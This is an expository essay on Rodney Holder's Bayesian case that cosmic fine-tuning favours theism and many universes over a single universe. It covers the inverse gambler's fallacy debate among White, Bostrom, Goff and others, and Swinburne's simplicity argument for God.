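# Rodney Holder on fine-tuning, many universes and theism

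## Fine-tuning, its rival explanations and the charge of fallacy

Fine-tuning, in cosmology and the philosophy of religion, is the fact that life requires the constants of physics and the initial conditions of the universe to lie in very narrow ranges. The constants are numbers such as the strength of gravity or the mass of the electron, which physicists have to measure because nobody can yet derive them from theory. Nick Bostrom, in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* (2002), put the number of these free parameters at about twenty. Had some of them been slightly different, there would apparently have been no galaxies or no chemistry, and so no life. Philosophers use the term without implying that anyone did the tuning. John Leslie, in *Universes* (1989), meant by it only that small changes in the universe's basic features would, as far as anyone can tell, have made the evolution of life impossible.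 A universe whose constants and initial conditions allow life to arise is called "life-permitting".

Rodney Holder took a doctorate in astrophysics at Oxford and later became an Anglican priest, according to his profile at St Edmund's College, Cambridge, *Revd Dr Rodney Holder*. *A Universe Designed for Life?*, one of his later articles, gives two examples of the precision at issue. The first concerns Ω, the density of the universe divided by the critical density, which separates universes that expand for ever from those that fall back in on themselves. Holder cites the cosmologist Martin Rees's figure that, one second after the Big Bang, Ω had to equal 1 to within one part in 10¹⁵. Outside that range the universe would have recollapsed or thinned out too quickly for stars to form. The second example is carbon, which stars make by fusing three helium nuclei. The reaction works only because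 carbon has an energy level in the right place, and the carbon survives only because oxygen has no energy level that would cause it to be used up. Holder relates these coincidences to the strong nuclear force, which binds atomic nuclei and whose strength has to be right to within about half a per cent.

The density example is the weaker of the two because, according to the theory of inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion in the first instant would drive Ω very close to 1. Holder replies that inflation itself needs tuning, a possibility Leslie had already raised in 1989. Leslie also conceded that some items on the usual lists are no doubt mistakes, but his case rested more on the number of clues than on any one of them.

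### Three hypotheses

Holder's "Fine-Tuning, Multiple Universes and Theism" (*Noûs*, 2002) compares three accounts of why the universe permits life. The first, theism, is that God designed it to do so. The second, the many-universes or multiverse hypothesis, is that very many universes exist with differing constants or initial conditions, so it is no great surprise if a few permit life. The third, the single-universe hypothesis, is that there is only one universe, it was not designed, and its fitness for life is a brute fact, with no further explanation. God could have made many universes, so "many universes" in this comparison means many universes without God.

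Although Holder is a priest who argues for design, he first defends the many-universes hypothesis against the charge that it rests on an elementary fallacy about probability. He concludes that fine-tuning supports both theism and many universes over a single universe. He then prefers theism because he considers it the simpler hypothesis and therefore the more probable one to begin with.

Both steps use Bayesian confirmation theory, an account of how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. The prior probability of a hypothesis is how probable it is before the evidence in question is counted. The likelihood is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. For two hypotheses A and B and some evidence F, Bayes's theorem gives

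P(A | F) / P(B | F) = [P(F | A) / P(F | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

where "P(A | F)" means the probability of A given F. In words, the odds after the evidence are the ratio of the likelihoods times the odds before it. The formula comes from writing out the theorem once for each hypothesis and dividing, which removes the overall probability of F, a number that nobody knows how to estimate. Suppose A starts out ten times less probable than B but makes the evidence a thousand times more probable. Then A ends up a hundred times more probable than B. If A and B give the evidence the same likelihood, the first factor is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

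Holder argues first about likelihoods and then about priors. In terms of likelihoods, the charge of fallacy is that our universe is exactly as likely to be fit for life if there is only one universe as if there are many. A theist has some reason to hope that the charge succeeds, because fine-tuning would then not support the many-universes hypothesis, the main rival to design. Holder rejects the charge, so he has to use the priors to argue for design over many universes.

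### The firing squad

Some people think fine-tuning needs no explanation. They argue that we shouldn't be surprised to observe a universe that permits life, because nobody could observe one that excludes it. Their premise describes an observation selection effect, a limit on what can be observed that comes from the conditions observers need to exist.

Leslie answered with a story in which fifty sharpshooters fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could reply that if they hadn't, he would not be there to consider the matter. He would be right, but their missing would still need an explanation. It is certain given that he is alive, but before they fired it was extremely improbable, at least if they were trying to hit him. Leslie offered two explanations. The sharpshooters may like the prisoner, which corresponds to design, or immensely many firing squads may be at work and he is among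 the rare survivors, which corresponds to many universes.

The selection effect and the existence of other universes, then, can explain fine-tuning only together. Leslie uses monkeys to show why other universes are not enough on their own. Mr Henry looks at a sonnet that, he is told, a monkey typed by chance. It hardly helps to explain the sonnet to add that vast numbers of other men are looking at other monkeys. Mr Thomas also has one monkey among vastly many, each with its own man, but an executioner shoots every man whose monkey fails to produce a sonnet. Only men who see a sonnet survive, and with enough monkeys it was almost certain that there would be such a man.

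Leslie was candid about what this does not show. Countless other universes, he wrote, could not have made it any more likely that *this* universe would turn out fit for life. They could only make it likely that some universe would, and whoever lived there would call it "ours". He thought that was enough. If you shoot an arrow blindly into a forest and hit Mr Brown, you have good evidence that the forest is full of people, even though the others did nothing to put Mr Brown in the arrow's path. The critics think it is nowhere near enough. (Holder himself, in the later article, doubts whether a huge ensemble of firing squads would make any difference to his survival, though in 2002 he was defending the inference to many universes.)

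### Hacking's gambler and White's universe

The ordinary gambler's fallacy is to think that a double six becomes more likely after a long run without one. In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking described the reverse error, which he named the inverse gambler's fallacy. In the passages that Bostrom quotes, a gambler enters a room just before a roll of two dice and asks to see the result before betting on how many rolls there have been that night. The dice come up double six, and the gambler decides that there have probably been quite a few rolls. But the chance of a double six on this roll was one in thirty-six, whether it was the first of the evening or the five-hundredth.

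Hacking argued that the gambler errs by reasoning from the vague fact that a double six came up at some point, despite knowing that this particular roll was a double six. In his example, John, an excellent swimmer, drowns in Lake Ontario while a hurricane is ravaging the Gulf of Mexico. It follows that John drowned in Lake Ontario or in the Gulf, and the best explanation of that vaguer claim would be the hurricane, which is absurd. So one should explain the most specific version of what one knows.

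Hacking was criticising the physicist John Wheeler's idea that the universe repeatedly expands, collapses and begins again with new constants. He exempted the view, which he attributed to Brandon Carter, that all possible universes exist, because the existence of ours would then follow by deduction, not chance. Bostrom finds this exemption hard to understand, with good reason. If Wheeler's cycles go on forever, with a fixed chance of a universe like ours in each, such a universe is virtually certain there too. In a 2000 paper, Roger White accepted Hacking's diagnosis without the exemption and applied it to any multiverse whose universes get their constants independently.

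White supposes that a big bang can produce any of n configurations of constants and initial conditions, T₁ to Tₙ, all equally probable, and that only T₁ permits life. A large n stands in for fine-tuning. He uses α as a name for our universe, the name sticking to it however it might have turned out. There are then two things that fine-tuning might be evidence of:

E: α has configuration T₁.

E′: some universe or other has configuration T₁.

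Take n = 1,000, and compare one universe with m = 500 universes, α among them. On the single-universe hypothesis E and E′ each have a probability of 0.001. With 500 independent universes, E′ is false only if every one of them misses T₁, so

P(E′ | 500 universes) = 1 − (999/1,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

which is nearly four hundred times higher. Anyone who learned E′ and nothing else should multiply the odds on 500 universes against one by nearly four hundred. The probability of E, meanwhile, has not moved from 0.001. The births of universes, White says, are "like independent rolls of a die", and α's roll comes up T₁ one time in a thousand whatever the other 499 do. On E the ratio of likelihoods is 1, and the odds stay put.

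We know both E and E′, but E is the stronger evidence, since it entails E′ but not vice versa. White holds that we should reason from E, because one may not set aside stronger evidence in favour of weaker. Suppose White feels sick, and somebody suggests that Adam got drunk last night. Adam's drinking would not make White any more likely to feel sick. It would make it more likely that someone in the room feels sick, and White does, but this is no reason to believe that Adam was drunk.

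White gave only examples. Draper, Draper and Pust (2007), in *Probabilistic Arguments for Multiple Universes*, worked out why the rule holds in this case and called the argument the "this universe" objection. If there is only one universe, learning that α is life-permitting adds nothing to E′, because α was the only candidate. If there are 500, the probability that α has T₁, given that at least one of them does, is 0.001 divided by 0.39, or about 1 in 394. The fact about α therefore favours one universe over 500 by a factor of 394, which cancels the factor of 394 by which E′ favoured 500. Draper and colleagues use the case of two universes, each with an even chance of permitting life. E′ then favours two universes over one by 3 to 2, and the fact about α cancels this by favouring one over two by the same ratio.

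Neil Manson and Michael Thrush (2003) challenged White's rule by imagining an oracle who knows every uranium atom by name and reports that only one atom in a sample, Fred, decayed during the past hour. Uranium decays so slowly that the sample almost certainly contains a great many atoms. But the presence of other atoms doesn't make Fred more likely to decay, so White's rule appears to forbid a good inference. Draper and colleagues reply that the oracle has also told us that Fred is in the sample, which is more likely if the sample has many atoms. If we had already known that Fred was there, learning only that it had decayed would have given us no evidence of other atoms.

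That reply seems right, but it also shows how much White's argument depends on what he counts as background knowledge. He takes α's existence as already known and asks only how α turned out.

### The sleepers

In 1988, long before White wrote, Leslie, P. J. McGrath and M. Whitaker each answered Hacking's gambler story by pointing out that it has no selection effect. The gambler could have walked in on any roll, whereas nobody can observe a lifeless universe. Bostrom repairs the story by keeping the gambler outside until a double six comes up. If the gambler knows about this arrangement, being let in gives him some reason to think that there have been many rolls.

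In *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, Philip Goff (2024) retells McGrath's own example, about a woman called Jane. She takes a nap while an unspecified number of players each roll a pair of dice once. She knows that somebody will wake her if, and only if, at least one player rolls a double six. She wakes and infers that there were several players. The inference is good, because her chance of waking would be 1 in 36 (a little under 0.03) with one player, but about 0.94 with a hundred.

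White answered by changing the arrangement. Jane is now one of an unspecified number of sleepers, each of whom has her own partner and wakes only if that partner rolls a double six. Her chance of waking was 1 in 36 whether there was one pair or a hundred, so when she wakes she learns nothing about any other pairs.

If either Jane is awake, somebody rolled a double six. Only McGrath's Jane would also be sure to be awake if anybody rolled one. White thinks that we are not in her position, because if some universe was going to be life-permitting, it might have been a different one, with different people in it. We could be sure of a place only if we had once been disembodied spirits, drifting about the multiverse until a habitable universe came along. Leslie had used nearly the same image in 1989 and was not troubled by it. He agreed that our births would be a matter of tremendous luck, but thought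 that with enough universes some set of living beings was likely to have luck of that kind. White can accept this and still deny that it gives those beings any evidence of other universes.

There is an awkwardness in both stories, which is that Jane exists before anyone rolls the dice, and we did not exist before our universe did. Goff removes it. His Jane owes her life to IVF, and discovers that the doctor, in the middle of a breakdown, rolled dice to decide whether to fertilise the egg and went ahead only because of a double six. It would be odd of her to conclude that many other doctors must have been doing the same. (If she concluded that her own doctor had rolled again and again over the same egg, that would be reasonable, but it would correspond to one universe with many tries at its constants.)

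Goff's case seems to answer the worry about who existed when. But the egg exists whether or not the dice come up sixes, just as White's Jane has the same partner whatever that partner rolls. White has to assume that our universe could likewise have had quite different constants and still been the same universe, which Holder denies.

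## Why Holder and Bostrom both reject the charge

In *Fine-tuning, multiple universes and theism*, Holder (2002) sets out to expose flaws in the charge of fallacy, one of which concerns the name α. White introduces α as a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible situation. "Mars" is an example. If another planet had formed close to the Sun, "the fourth planet" would have referred to something else, but "Mars" would still have referred to Mars. White is therefore claiming that our universe itself might have been lifeless.

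In the passage that Goff quotes, Holder calls this a "modal fallacy", a mistake about what is possible and what is necessary. He proposes to assume instead that our universe has configuration T₁ by definition. T₁ is then an essential property of our universe, one it could not lack and still be the same universe. A big bang with other constants would have produced a different universe. Holder also assumes that T₁ can occur only once. It follows that our universe exists if and only if some universe has T₁.

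Holder asks whether our universe would have existed at all, while White asked only how it had turned out. This changes the result in White's model, which has 1,000 equally probable configurations and either one universe or 500. If there is one universe, the probability that it is ours is 0.001. If there are 500, and no configuration can occur twice, the probability that ours is among them is 500/1,000, or 0.5. (With independent rolls, which allow repeats, it would be 0.39.) The existence of our universe therefore multiplies the odds on 500 universes against one by 500.

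Holder's model, which Draper and colleagues set out, has 100 possible universes. Ten of them permit life, and ours is one of the ten. His many-universes hypothesis is that all 100 exist. Some life-permitting universe is certain to exist on that hypothesis, but has a probability of only 1/10 if there is just one universe, so its existence favours many universes by a factor of 10. The existence of *our* universe favours them by a factor of 100. Holder accepts White's rule that one should reason from the stronger evidence, but he thinks the stronger evidence supports the many-universes hypothesis more than the weaker evidence does.

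### Are the constants essential?

We can use a rigid name for something and still say, without fallacy, that it might have been different. "Mars" is rigid, and Mars might have had no moons. Holder needs a reason to think that a universe couldn't have had different constants, and Goff argues that the rigidity of α can't provide one. We can fix what α names by pointing at the world around us and meaning everything connected to it in space and time, without mentioning the constants. Even if we pick out our universe as the nearby thing with configuration T₁, it doesn't follow that it had to have T₁. Similarly, people pick out water as the colourless stuff that falls from the sky, but there could have been water that never fell from any sky.

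Holder's proof therefore fails, though his conclusion could still be true. Manson and Thrush made a more cautious claim a year later. They said that, on some theories of what makes a universe the one it is, its constants are its essence, and that White had not argued against those theories. This claim is easier to defend than Holder's, but it only exposes a gap in White's argument and gives no reason to believe in other universes.

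In a 2005 paper that Goff discusses, Cory Juhl tried to show that there is such a reason whether or not the constants are essential. If they are, Holder's reasoning works. If they aren't, our universe must be distinguished by a bare "thisness" (philosophers say haecceity), and the more universes there are, the more likely it is that one of them has ours. Goff objects that there are surely infinitely many possible thisnesses, so with any finite number of universes the probability of ours is still one over infinity. Constants raise a similar difficulty because each could take infinitely many values, but we can consider only the range in which physicists can tell whether life is possible. We can't do the same for thisnesses, because they have no features that could define a range.

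Goff's objection from physics is harder for Holder to answer. In one version of inflation, the rapid expansion stops only in patches, and each patch becomes a "bubble" universe like ours. String theory allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ shapes for the hidden dimensions of space, each with its own particles and forces. If both theories are true, random processes may settle the constants of each bubble as it forms. Goff thinks it natural to identify a bubble by the region of space it grew from, much as the philosopher Saul Kripke held that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg. That region might easily have ended up with constants that exclude life. The constants of our universe would then be contingent, meaning they could have been different, and White's dice would be a good analogy.

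The same theory casts doubt on Holder's assumption that T₁ occurs only once. If bubbles go on forming for ever and there are only 10⁵⁰⁰ shapes, we should expect repeats, and two bubbles in different places are two universes. A defender of Holder could say that a bubble has both its place and its constants essentially. Goff replies that the original region would then have to be replaced by a new object, or come to constitute one, when it is more natural to say that it grows into a universe as an embryo grows into an adult. This reply is persuasive for the multiverse that physicists most often use to explain fine-tuning, but it doesn't settle the question for other kinds, and string theory is itself speculative.

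Holder later doubted whether extra firing squads would make any difference to his own survival. That doubt is in tension with his 2002 answer, since Leslie used the firing squad story to support the inference to many universes. Holder could hold both views. A prisoner who dies is still that prisoner, so survival is not one of his essential properties, whereas on Holder's account a lifeless universe would not have been ours. But then the whole argument depends on the claim about essential properties, and the firing squad no longer illustrates it.

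### What happens to life in Holder's argument

Suppose a lifeless universe with configuration T₆ had existed. More universes would have made T₆ more likely to occur, so by Holder's reasoning T₆ would have supported many universes just as strongly as T₁ does. Nobody would have been there to notice, but Goff thinks we can still ask what T₆ would have supported. Draper and colleagues make the same complaint about the model with 100 universes, because the factor of 100 stays the same whether ten of the possible universes permit life or all of them do. They therefore call Holder's reasoning a cosmological argument, which starts from the mere existence of our universe, rather than a fine-tuning argument.

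In *On Essentialist and Anti-Essentialist Replies to the This-Universe Objection*, Boyce raises a problem for theists as well as for believers in many universes. If we treat α's existence as already known, as White does, and α has its constants essentially, then the probability that α permits life is 1 whether there is one universe, there are many, or God designed it. Fine-tuning would then not be evidence for anything, including design. Boyce says theists can avoid this result by saying that we don't know whether the constants are essential. Holder asserts that they are, so he can avoid it only by treating α's existence as part of the evidence rather than as already known.

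Draper and colleagues doubt that he is entitled to do so. Holder describes background knowledge as what we take for granted in any situation, such as the rules of logic. They reply that each of us also takes our own existence for granted in any situation. In Holder's model we could have existed only in our own universe, so anyone who grants that she exists in some universe can be certain that ours exists, however many others there are. They also suggest that nobody can rationally be less than certain of her own existence, even hypothetically, so "I exist" can't be evidence for anything. Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, disagrees. He finds it disconcerting but perfectly coherent to suspend the belief that one exists and ask how probable it was. A theist who argues from fine-tuning needs Bradley to be right. If our existence has to stay in the background,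 and we also take it as known that we could exist only in a life-permitting universe, then we are already certain that ours permits life, and that fact cannot support design.

### Bostrom's symmetry and the universe of light

Bostrom rejects the charge without any claim about essential properties. In *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, he first argues against White from symmetry. On White's view, E′, the fact that some universe permits life, supports many universes, but this support vanishes once we learn that α permits life. So, given E′, learning that α is the life-permitting universe must lower the probability of many universes. But then learning that it was some other universe would have to raise that probability. Bostrom sees no reason to treat α so differently from the other universes.

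White does have a reason. He takes it as known that α exists, whether alone or with other universes. If the life-permitting universe turned out to be a different one, there would have to be more than one universe, so the probability of many would go up. Bostrom's point that we are in α only because it permits life is more convincing. Nobody has ever known that α existed before learning whether it permitted life, yet White's calculation puts us in that position.

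Bostrom also questions White's premise that the births of universes are like independent rolls of a die. In the physicist Lee Smolin's theory, for instance, new universes form from black holes and inherit some of their parents' properties. Boyce reasonably sets such theories aside, because White is attacking the claim that chance variation and a selection effect are enough by themselves.

Bostrom's more general point is that independence in physical chance does not guarantee independence in rational credence, the degree of belief a person ought to have. He imagines three equally probable worlds, each containing one big universe and one small one. The first contains big universe a and small universe d, the second b and e, and the third c and e. No universe affects any other, but someone who learns that she is in e can rule out the first world, so her credence that the big universe is b or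 c rises from two-thirds to 1. To show that credences are also linked in White's model, Bostrom needs an account of how we come by our evidence.

Holder also has to explain how other universes could make it more probable that α permits life. His answer, in effect, is that they make it more probable that α exists. Bostrom rejects this answer, though he discusses it in general terms and doesn't attribute it to Holder. If α had contained nothing but chaotic light, other universes would have made its existence more probable too. A universe of chaotic light would then be evidence of many universes, which seems wrong. This is the same difficulty as Goff's T₆, and Holder's argument has no evident way around it.

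Some defenders of many universes, including Leslie, reply that a universe with life is surprising in a way that a universe of light is not. Similarly, a hundred heads in a row is surprising, unlike an equally improbable jumble of heads and tails. Bostrom doesn't think this helps. He uses Paul Horwich's analysis, on which an improbable fact is surprising if it casts serious doubt on our assumptions about the circumstances, and if some rival view, not too improbable to begin with, would make it highly probable. To show that life is surprising in this sense, one must already have shown that a rival such as the many-universes hypothesis makes it highly probable, so the appeal to surprise adds nothing to the argument.

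### The angel and the messenger

Bostrom presents his own solution as a parable. God has gone away to create either one universe or many, and an angel thinks the two equally likely. A messenger then reports that α exists. The angel's conclusion should depend on how the messenger came to report this. If he went to find out whether α in particular existed, his report is evidence of many universes. But if he reported whichever universe he happened to find, it is no evidence, because he would have had a universe to report whether God had created one or many.

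Holder's argument depends on the first kind of messenger. Bostrom says that our situation is different, since nobody picked α from a list of possible universes and then discovered that it was real. The second kind is closer, but he might have reported a universe without observers, and we could never have observed such a universe. So Bostrom has the messenger look only for a universe with observers. If God intended to make at least one, the angel learns nothing from the report about how many universes there are. If God left it to chance, and observers were unlikely in any given universe, the report is evidence for many universes, because with only one universe the messenger would probably have had nothing to report.

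Only the fact that *some* universe has observers matters here. Learning that this universe is α makes no difference, because two effects cancel. Suppose that ten universes with observers are possible, all equally likely, and compare a theory on which one of them exists with a theory on which five do. α is five times as likely to exist on the second theory, but if it exists, the messenger is only a fifth as likely to choose it. The report therefore has a probability of 1/10 on both theories. The universe of light loses its evidential force for the same reason. It is more likely to exist if there are many universes, but a messenger who looks at universes at random is then correspondingly less likely to pick it.

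For Holder's 100 universes, Bostrom's method gives a factor of 10 and Holder's gives 100. If all of them exist, the messenger has a 1/10 chance of choosing ours from the ten with observers. If only one exists, the chance that it is ours is 1/100. Bostrom and Holder would also disagree about how many universes to believe in. If fifty of the hundred were picked at random, there would be a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one had observers. So by Bostrom's method the evidence hardly favours a hundred universes over fifty, while by Holder's it favours a hundred by two to one.

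In the last version of the parable, the messenger chooses an observer at random, not a universe, so universes with large populations get more weight. There is no messenger in reality, but his choice corresponds to what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, that one should reason as if one were a random member of a suitable class of observers. White would object that a different life-permitting universe would have held different people, yet someone who follows Bostrom's rule reasons as though she were sure to be one of the observers, whoever they turned out to be. Bostrom can answer that this is a rule for forming beliefs and doesn't require anyone to have existed in the multiverse before birth. Much of their disagreement is about whether it is the right rule.

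### The dispute since 2002

Bradley defends the inference to many universes with an analogy to an urn. One coin toss decides whether the urn holds one ball or two, and a further toss for each ball decides whether that ball is big or small. If the only way out is a hole too narrow for big balls, a small ball comes out with a probability of 3/4 when there are two balls and 1/2 when there is one. Seeing a small ball come out therefore raises the probability of two balls from 1/2 to 3/5. If the hole is wide enough for any ball and one comes out at random, the probability that it is small is 1/2 in both cases, so a small ball is no evidence for two balls. Bradley thinks our observation of our universe is like the narrow-hole case, because we could not have observed a lifeless universe.

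Bradley has a separate answer for anyone who thinks that we could not have lived in a different universe, and here he comes close to Holder. Imagine a million people, each assigned to one possible roll of the dice. If the dice will be rolled only once, only the person assigned to that roll goes to the laboratory to sleep. If they will be rolled a million times, everyone goes. Each sleeper wakes only if her own roll is a double six. Someone who wakes has excellent evidence of a million rolls, but Bradley concedes that this evidence comes from her being in the laboratory at all and that the double six adds nothing to it. In the same way, the existence of our universe would be evidence for many universes but its constants would not, which brings back the example of the universe of light.

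Boyce thinks that White's objection survives even if we could have lived elsewhere. Once we know that α exists, a given person's chance of turning up in α is like a marble's chance of coming out of an urn on a particular draw, and other draws don't affect it. Saad takes the opposite side in *Fine-Tuning Should Make Us More Confident that Other Universes Exist*. He answers White with a simple model that uses a distinction between ideal and non-ideal evidential support. He grants that this model misses important features of our situation and introduces another to capture them.

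Boyce and Swenson argue in *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse* that if White is right, fine-tuning tends to count against many universes. A designer who wants life somewhere must put it in α if α is the only universe, but could leave α lifeless if there are others. So if there is a designer, α is more likely to permit life when it is the only universe. If there is no designer, White's argument implies that the number of universes doesn't affect whether α permits life. Taken together, the two cases imply that the fact that α permits life favours a single universe.

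Boyce and Swenson assume that design is equally probable whether there is one universe or many. If many universes made design more probable, the result could be reversed. They also grant that the mere existence of our universe may be some evidence of others. Their conclusion requires giving design some credence and accepting White's premise that, without design, other universes make no difference to α. Holder disagrees with them about that premise.

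## Why Holder prefers God to many universes

Holder defends the many-universes hypothesis against White's objection, which would have given a theist the quickest way to reject it. Fine-tuning still counts heavily against a single universe, but in the 2002 paper Holder bases his case for God over many universes on the claim that design is simpler and so "arguably" has the higher prior probability.

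### A worked example

Suppose that before considering fine-tuning we give a single universe a probability of 0.94, God 0.05 and many universes 0.01. These numbers are illustrative, and Holder does not propose them as a set.

We can take the likelihood of life in a single universe from Holder's later article *Our Life-Friendly Universe*, which uses a figure from the philosopher Robin Collins. Collins argues that intelligent life would be impossible if gravity were more than about 10⁹ times its actual strength. A universe of some kind could exist with gravity up to about 10³⁸ times its actual strength, at which point it would equal the strong nuclear force. If every strength in that range is equally probable, the chance of one that permits life is 10⁹/10³⁸, or 10⁻²⁹. In the same article Holder supposes, for the sake of argument, that God would make a universe like ours with a probability of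 0.1. We assume a probability of 0.5 that many universes would include one with life, because there might be too few of them or too little variation among them.

Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, and dividing by the total of 0.01, gives the probabilities after the evidence.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single universe | 0.94 | 10⁻²⁹ | 9.4 × 10⁻³⁰ | about 10⁻²⁷ |
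| God | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Many universes | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The probability of a single universe has fallen from near certainty to almost zero. God and many universes tie, because God starts out five times more probable, but life is five times less probable given God than given many universes. A small change to any of the two priors and two likelihoods would break the tie. Holder reports that the physicist Paul Davies considers God and many universes equally probable at the outset, and with equal priors many universes would end up five times more probable than God. If God's prior were more than ten times that of many universes, God would remain more probable even if many universes made life certain.

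The figure of 10⁻²⁹ looks the most exact of the six but matters least. It depends on treating equal ranges as equally probable, and the result varies with which quantity one measures. Swinburne (2005) gives an example in *Prior Probabilities in the Argument From Fine Tuning*. Newton's gravitational constant, G, could be replaced by a quantity d, defined as 1 divided by the cube root of G. If d is as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 0 and 0.5, then G is as likely to lie between 1 and 8 as to exceed 8. Treating equal ranges of G as equally probable would not give that result. Swinburne's remedy is to write each law in its simplest form, which here means using G. This rule is sensible but hardly a proof. Even so, the single universe would match its rivals only if its likelihood were about 0.005, so Collins's figure could be wrong by twenty orders of magnitude without affecting the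 outcome.

The figure of 0.5 for many universes is more open to challenge, because it holds only if Holder was right to reject White's charge. If White is right, the figure for many universes is also 10⁻²⁹, and the hypothesis drops out of contention.

### One God or a great many universes

Holder shares his view of simplicity with Richard Swinburne, an Oxford philosopher of religion, who has worked it out in more detail. Swinburne considers a hypothesis simpler if it involves fewer things, kinds of thing, properties and laws, and if the laws need only simple mathematics. He thinks science would be impossible without some such standard. Someone could add a term to Newton's law of gravity that stays at zero until the galaxies are as far apart as they will be tomorrow. The altered law would fit every observation so far as well as Newton's, and we reject it only because it is more complicated.

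Usually we can also ask how well a hypothesis fits what we know about neighbouring subjects. If an astronomer proposes a planet around a distant star, we can compare it with the planets we know about elsewhere. But theism and its rivals purport to explain everything, which leaves no neighbouring subjects. Swinburne concludes that their prior probabilities depend on simplicity alone. (He also marks a hypothesis down for its "scope", meaning how much it tells us and how precisely, but he considers theism and naturalism equal in that respect.)

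Swinburne argues that God is simple because an unlimited degree of a property is simpler than a large but limited degree. He points out that scientists preferred to suppose that light travelled infinitely fast until they found evidence that it didn't. Likewise, he thinks a God with unlimited power, knowledge and freedom is simpler than a god with some particular large amount of each. Swinburne doesn't extend this preference to numbers of things. He says astronomers shouldn't postulate more planets than they need, and he calls it "the height of irrationality" to postulate infinitely many unconnected universes merely to avoid theism. Holder adds that each universe would itself be complex, so the hypothesis is complex in both the number of universes and the nature of each. He also thinks God is simple partly because God exists necessarily and has his power and knowledge necessarily.

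### Universes or laws

The cosmologist Max Tegmark, whom Swinburne criticises, instead measures a theory's simplicity by how few symbols it takes to state. On that measure, a whole set can be simpler than one of its members. A few equations pick out all the universes that obey them, but describing just one of those universes would also take a vast amount of data about its initial state. The simplest theory would then be that every possible universe exists. Swinburne replies that the number of symbols depends on the language, since we could write any theory as "a = b" if we gave a and b complicated enough meanings. He adds that when we explain things, we postulate as few entities as we need.

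The reply about language is good. The reply about entities is less convincing, because nobody objects to a theory of star formation for implying billions of stars. M. C. Bradley (2002; not the Bradley of the urn) holds in *The fine-tuning argument* that simplicity depends on the number of kinds of thing, not the number of things. He was criticising Swinburne's case for one god over several, but his rule would also help many universes, since if they were all of one kind, adding more would not add complexity.

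The rule causes further trouble for theism. A vast number of possible gods, and groups of gods, would have been as likely as the traditional God to make a universe with life. Bradley argues that if simplicity doesn't make some of them more probable than others, they have to share the probability, and each gets a negligible amount. Holder replies that a single designer better explains why the laws of physics are the same everywhere, though gods who co-operated could presumably have made the laws uniform too. In any case, sharing the probability counts more against the traditional God than against design in general, since the combined probability of all the designers would stay the same.

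Holder grants that a multiverse becomes more plausible if some theory naturally gives rise to many universes. He has in mind string theory combined with inflation, which he regards as speculative. On such a theory, we would postulate only the laws and a starting state, and the universes would follow from them. Swinburne (2012) goes further in *Bayes, God, and the Multiverse*. To give his opponents as much as possible, he assumes that some multiverse theories are simpler than any single-universe theory. For instance, a multiverse theory might derive three of the four forces from one general law and let the constants vary from universe to universe. He still considers God far simpler, because any such theory would need quantum theory, relativity, forces of both attraction and repulsion, and something physical for them to act on.

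By this stage the number of universes hardly matters, and the comparison is between one unlimited mind and one set of laws. This is much harder to judge than a comparison between one God and countless universes. Swinburne drew his criteria from cases in which scientists, historians and detectives choose between hypotheses, and none of those cases involved a mind without a body.

Swinburne believes that a hypothesis has a correct prior probability, which anyone could in principle work out. In *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence* (2006), Monton cites Holder's 2002 paper as one source for the form of the fine-tuning argument. He thinks the argument does best if we read its probabilities as personal degrees of belief. Reasonable people can then disagree about them, and fine-tuning may be evidence for God given one person's opinions but not another's. If Monton is right, Holder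 can persuade people who share his sense of simplicity, but he can't show that everyone else is unreasonable. By his 2004 book, *God, the Multiverse, and Everything*, Holder no longer relied on the priors alone. He argued that design is superior in explanatory power as well as in initial plausibility.

### Would God make a universe with life?

However simple God may be, fine-tuning supports theism only if God was reasonably likely to make a universe with life. M. C. Bradley questions what entitles us to think so. If somebody shuffles a pack of cards and deals them in perfect order, we suspect a trick because we know that a prankster would choose that order, although it is no less probable than any other (about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷). Swinburne thinks God would choose life because conscious life is good and God would recognise this. But Bradley says the argument then works only for people who already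 believe in objective value, value that doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

A theist might say only that God values life, and leave open whether life is objectively valuable. Bradley answers that we could just as easily imagine a god who valued some particular lifeless universe. That god would make the lifeless universe as probable as the traditional God makes ours, so life would no longer be special evidence of design.

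Holder replies that most of us do think our existence has real value. Our universe has produced creatures who can understand it, appreciate its beauty and exercise moral responsibility, while most of the alternatives would be dead and boring. To illustrate this, he takes up the physicist Richard Feynman's joke about the amazing chance of seeing the number plate ARW 357 in a car park, when any other plate would have been just as improbable. Holder, however, had a schoolmaster called A. R. Williams, who collected classic cars and was born on 3 May 1907. When a 1920 Wolseley with that plate turned up in the school car park, chance was not the best explanation, because the plate matched Williams's initials and date of birth.

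The example doesn't answer Bradley's objection. The plate mattered to Mr Williams, and we know about Mr Williams independently of the plate. Holder needs to show that life would matter to whoever made the universe. To do this he relies on objective value, which he admits is controversial.

Donahue (2024), in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, gives an answer that assumes less. Even people who reject objective value should allow some chance that they are wrong. Donahue supposes that this chance is one in a billion and that, if they are wrong, a designer would have a one-in-a-billion chance of making a universe with life. Multiplying the two chances gives 10⁻¹⁸, which is still far higher than the 10⁻¹³⁶ that Luke Barnes has estimated for a fine-tuned universe without God.

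This is enough to favour God over a single universe. But if we replace 0.1 with 10⁻¹⁸ in the worked example, many universes are 10¹⁷ times more probable than God. Holder accepts that other universes could explain fine-tuning, so he needs a substantial probability that God would make life, not just one far above 10⁻¹³⁶.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can supply one. Elliott Sober, whom Donahue quotes, thinks that the less a designer resembles a human, the less we know about what it would do. Neil Manson points to God's bewildering range of options. An all-powerful God could have made minds without bodies, or used miracles to keep creatures alive under laws that would otherwise rule them out. Neither would have required fine-tuning.

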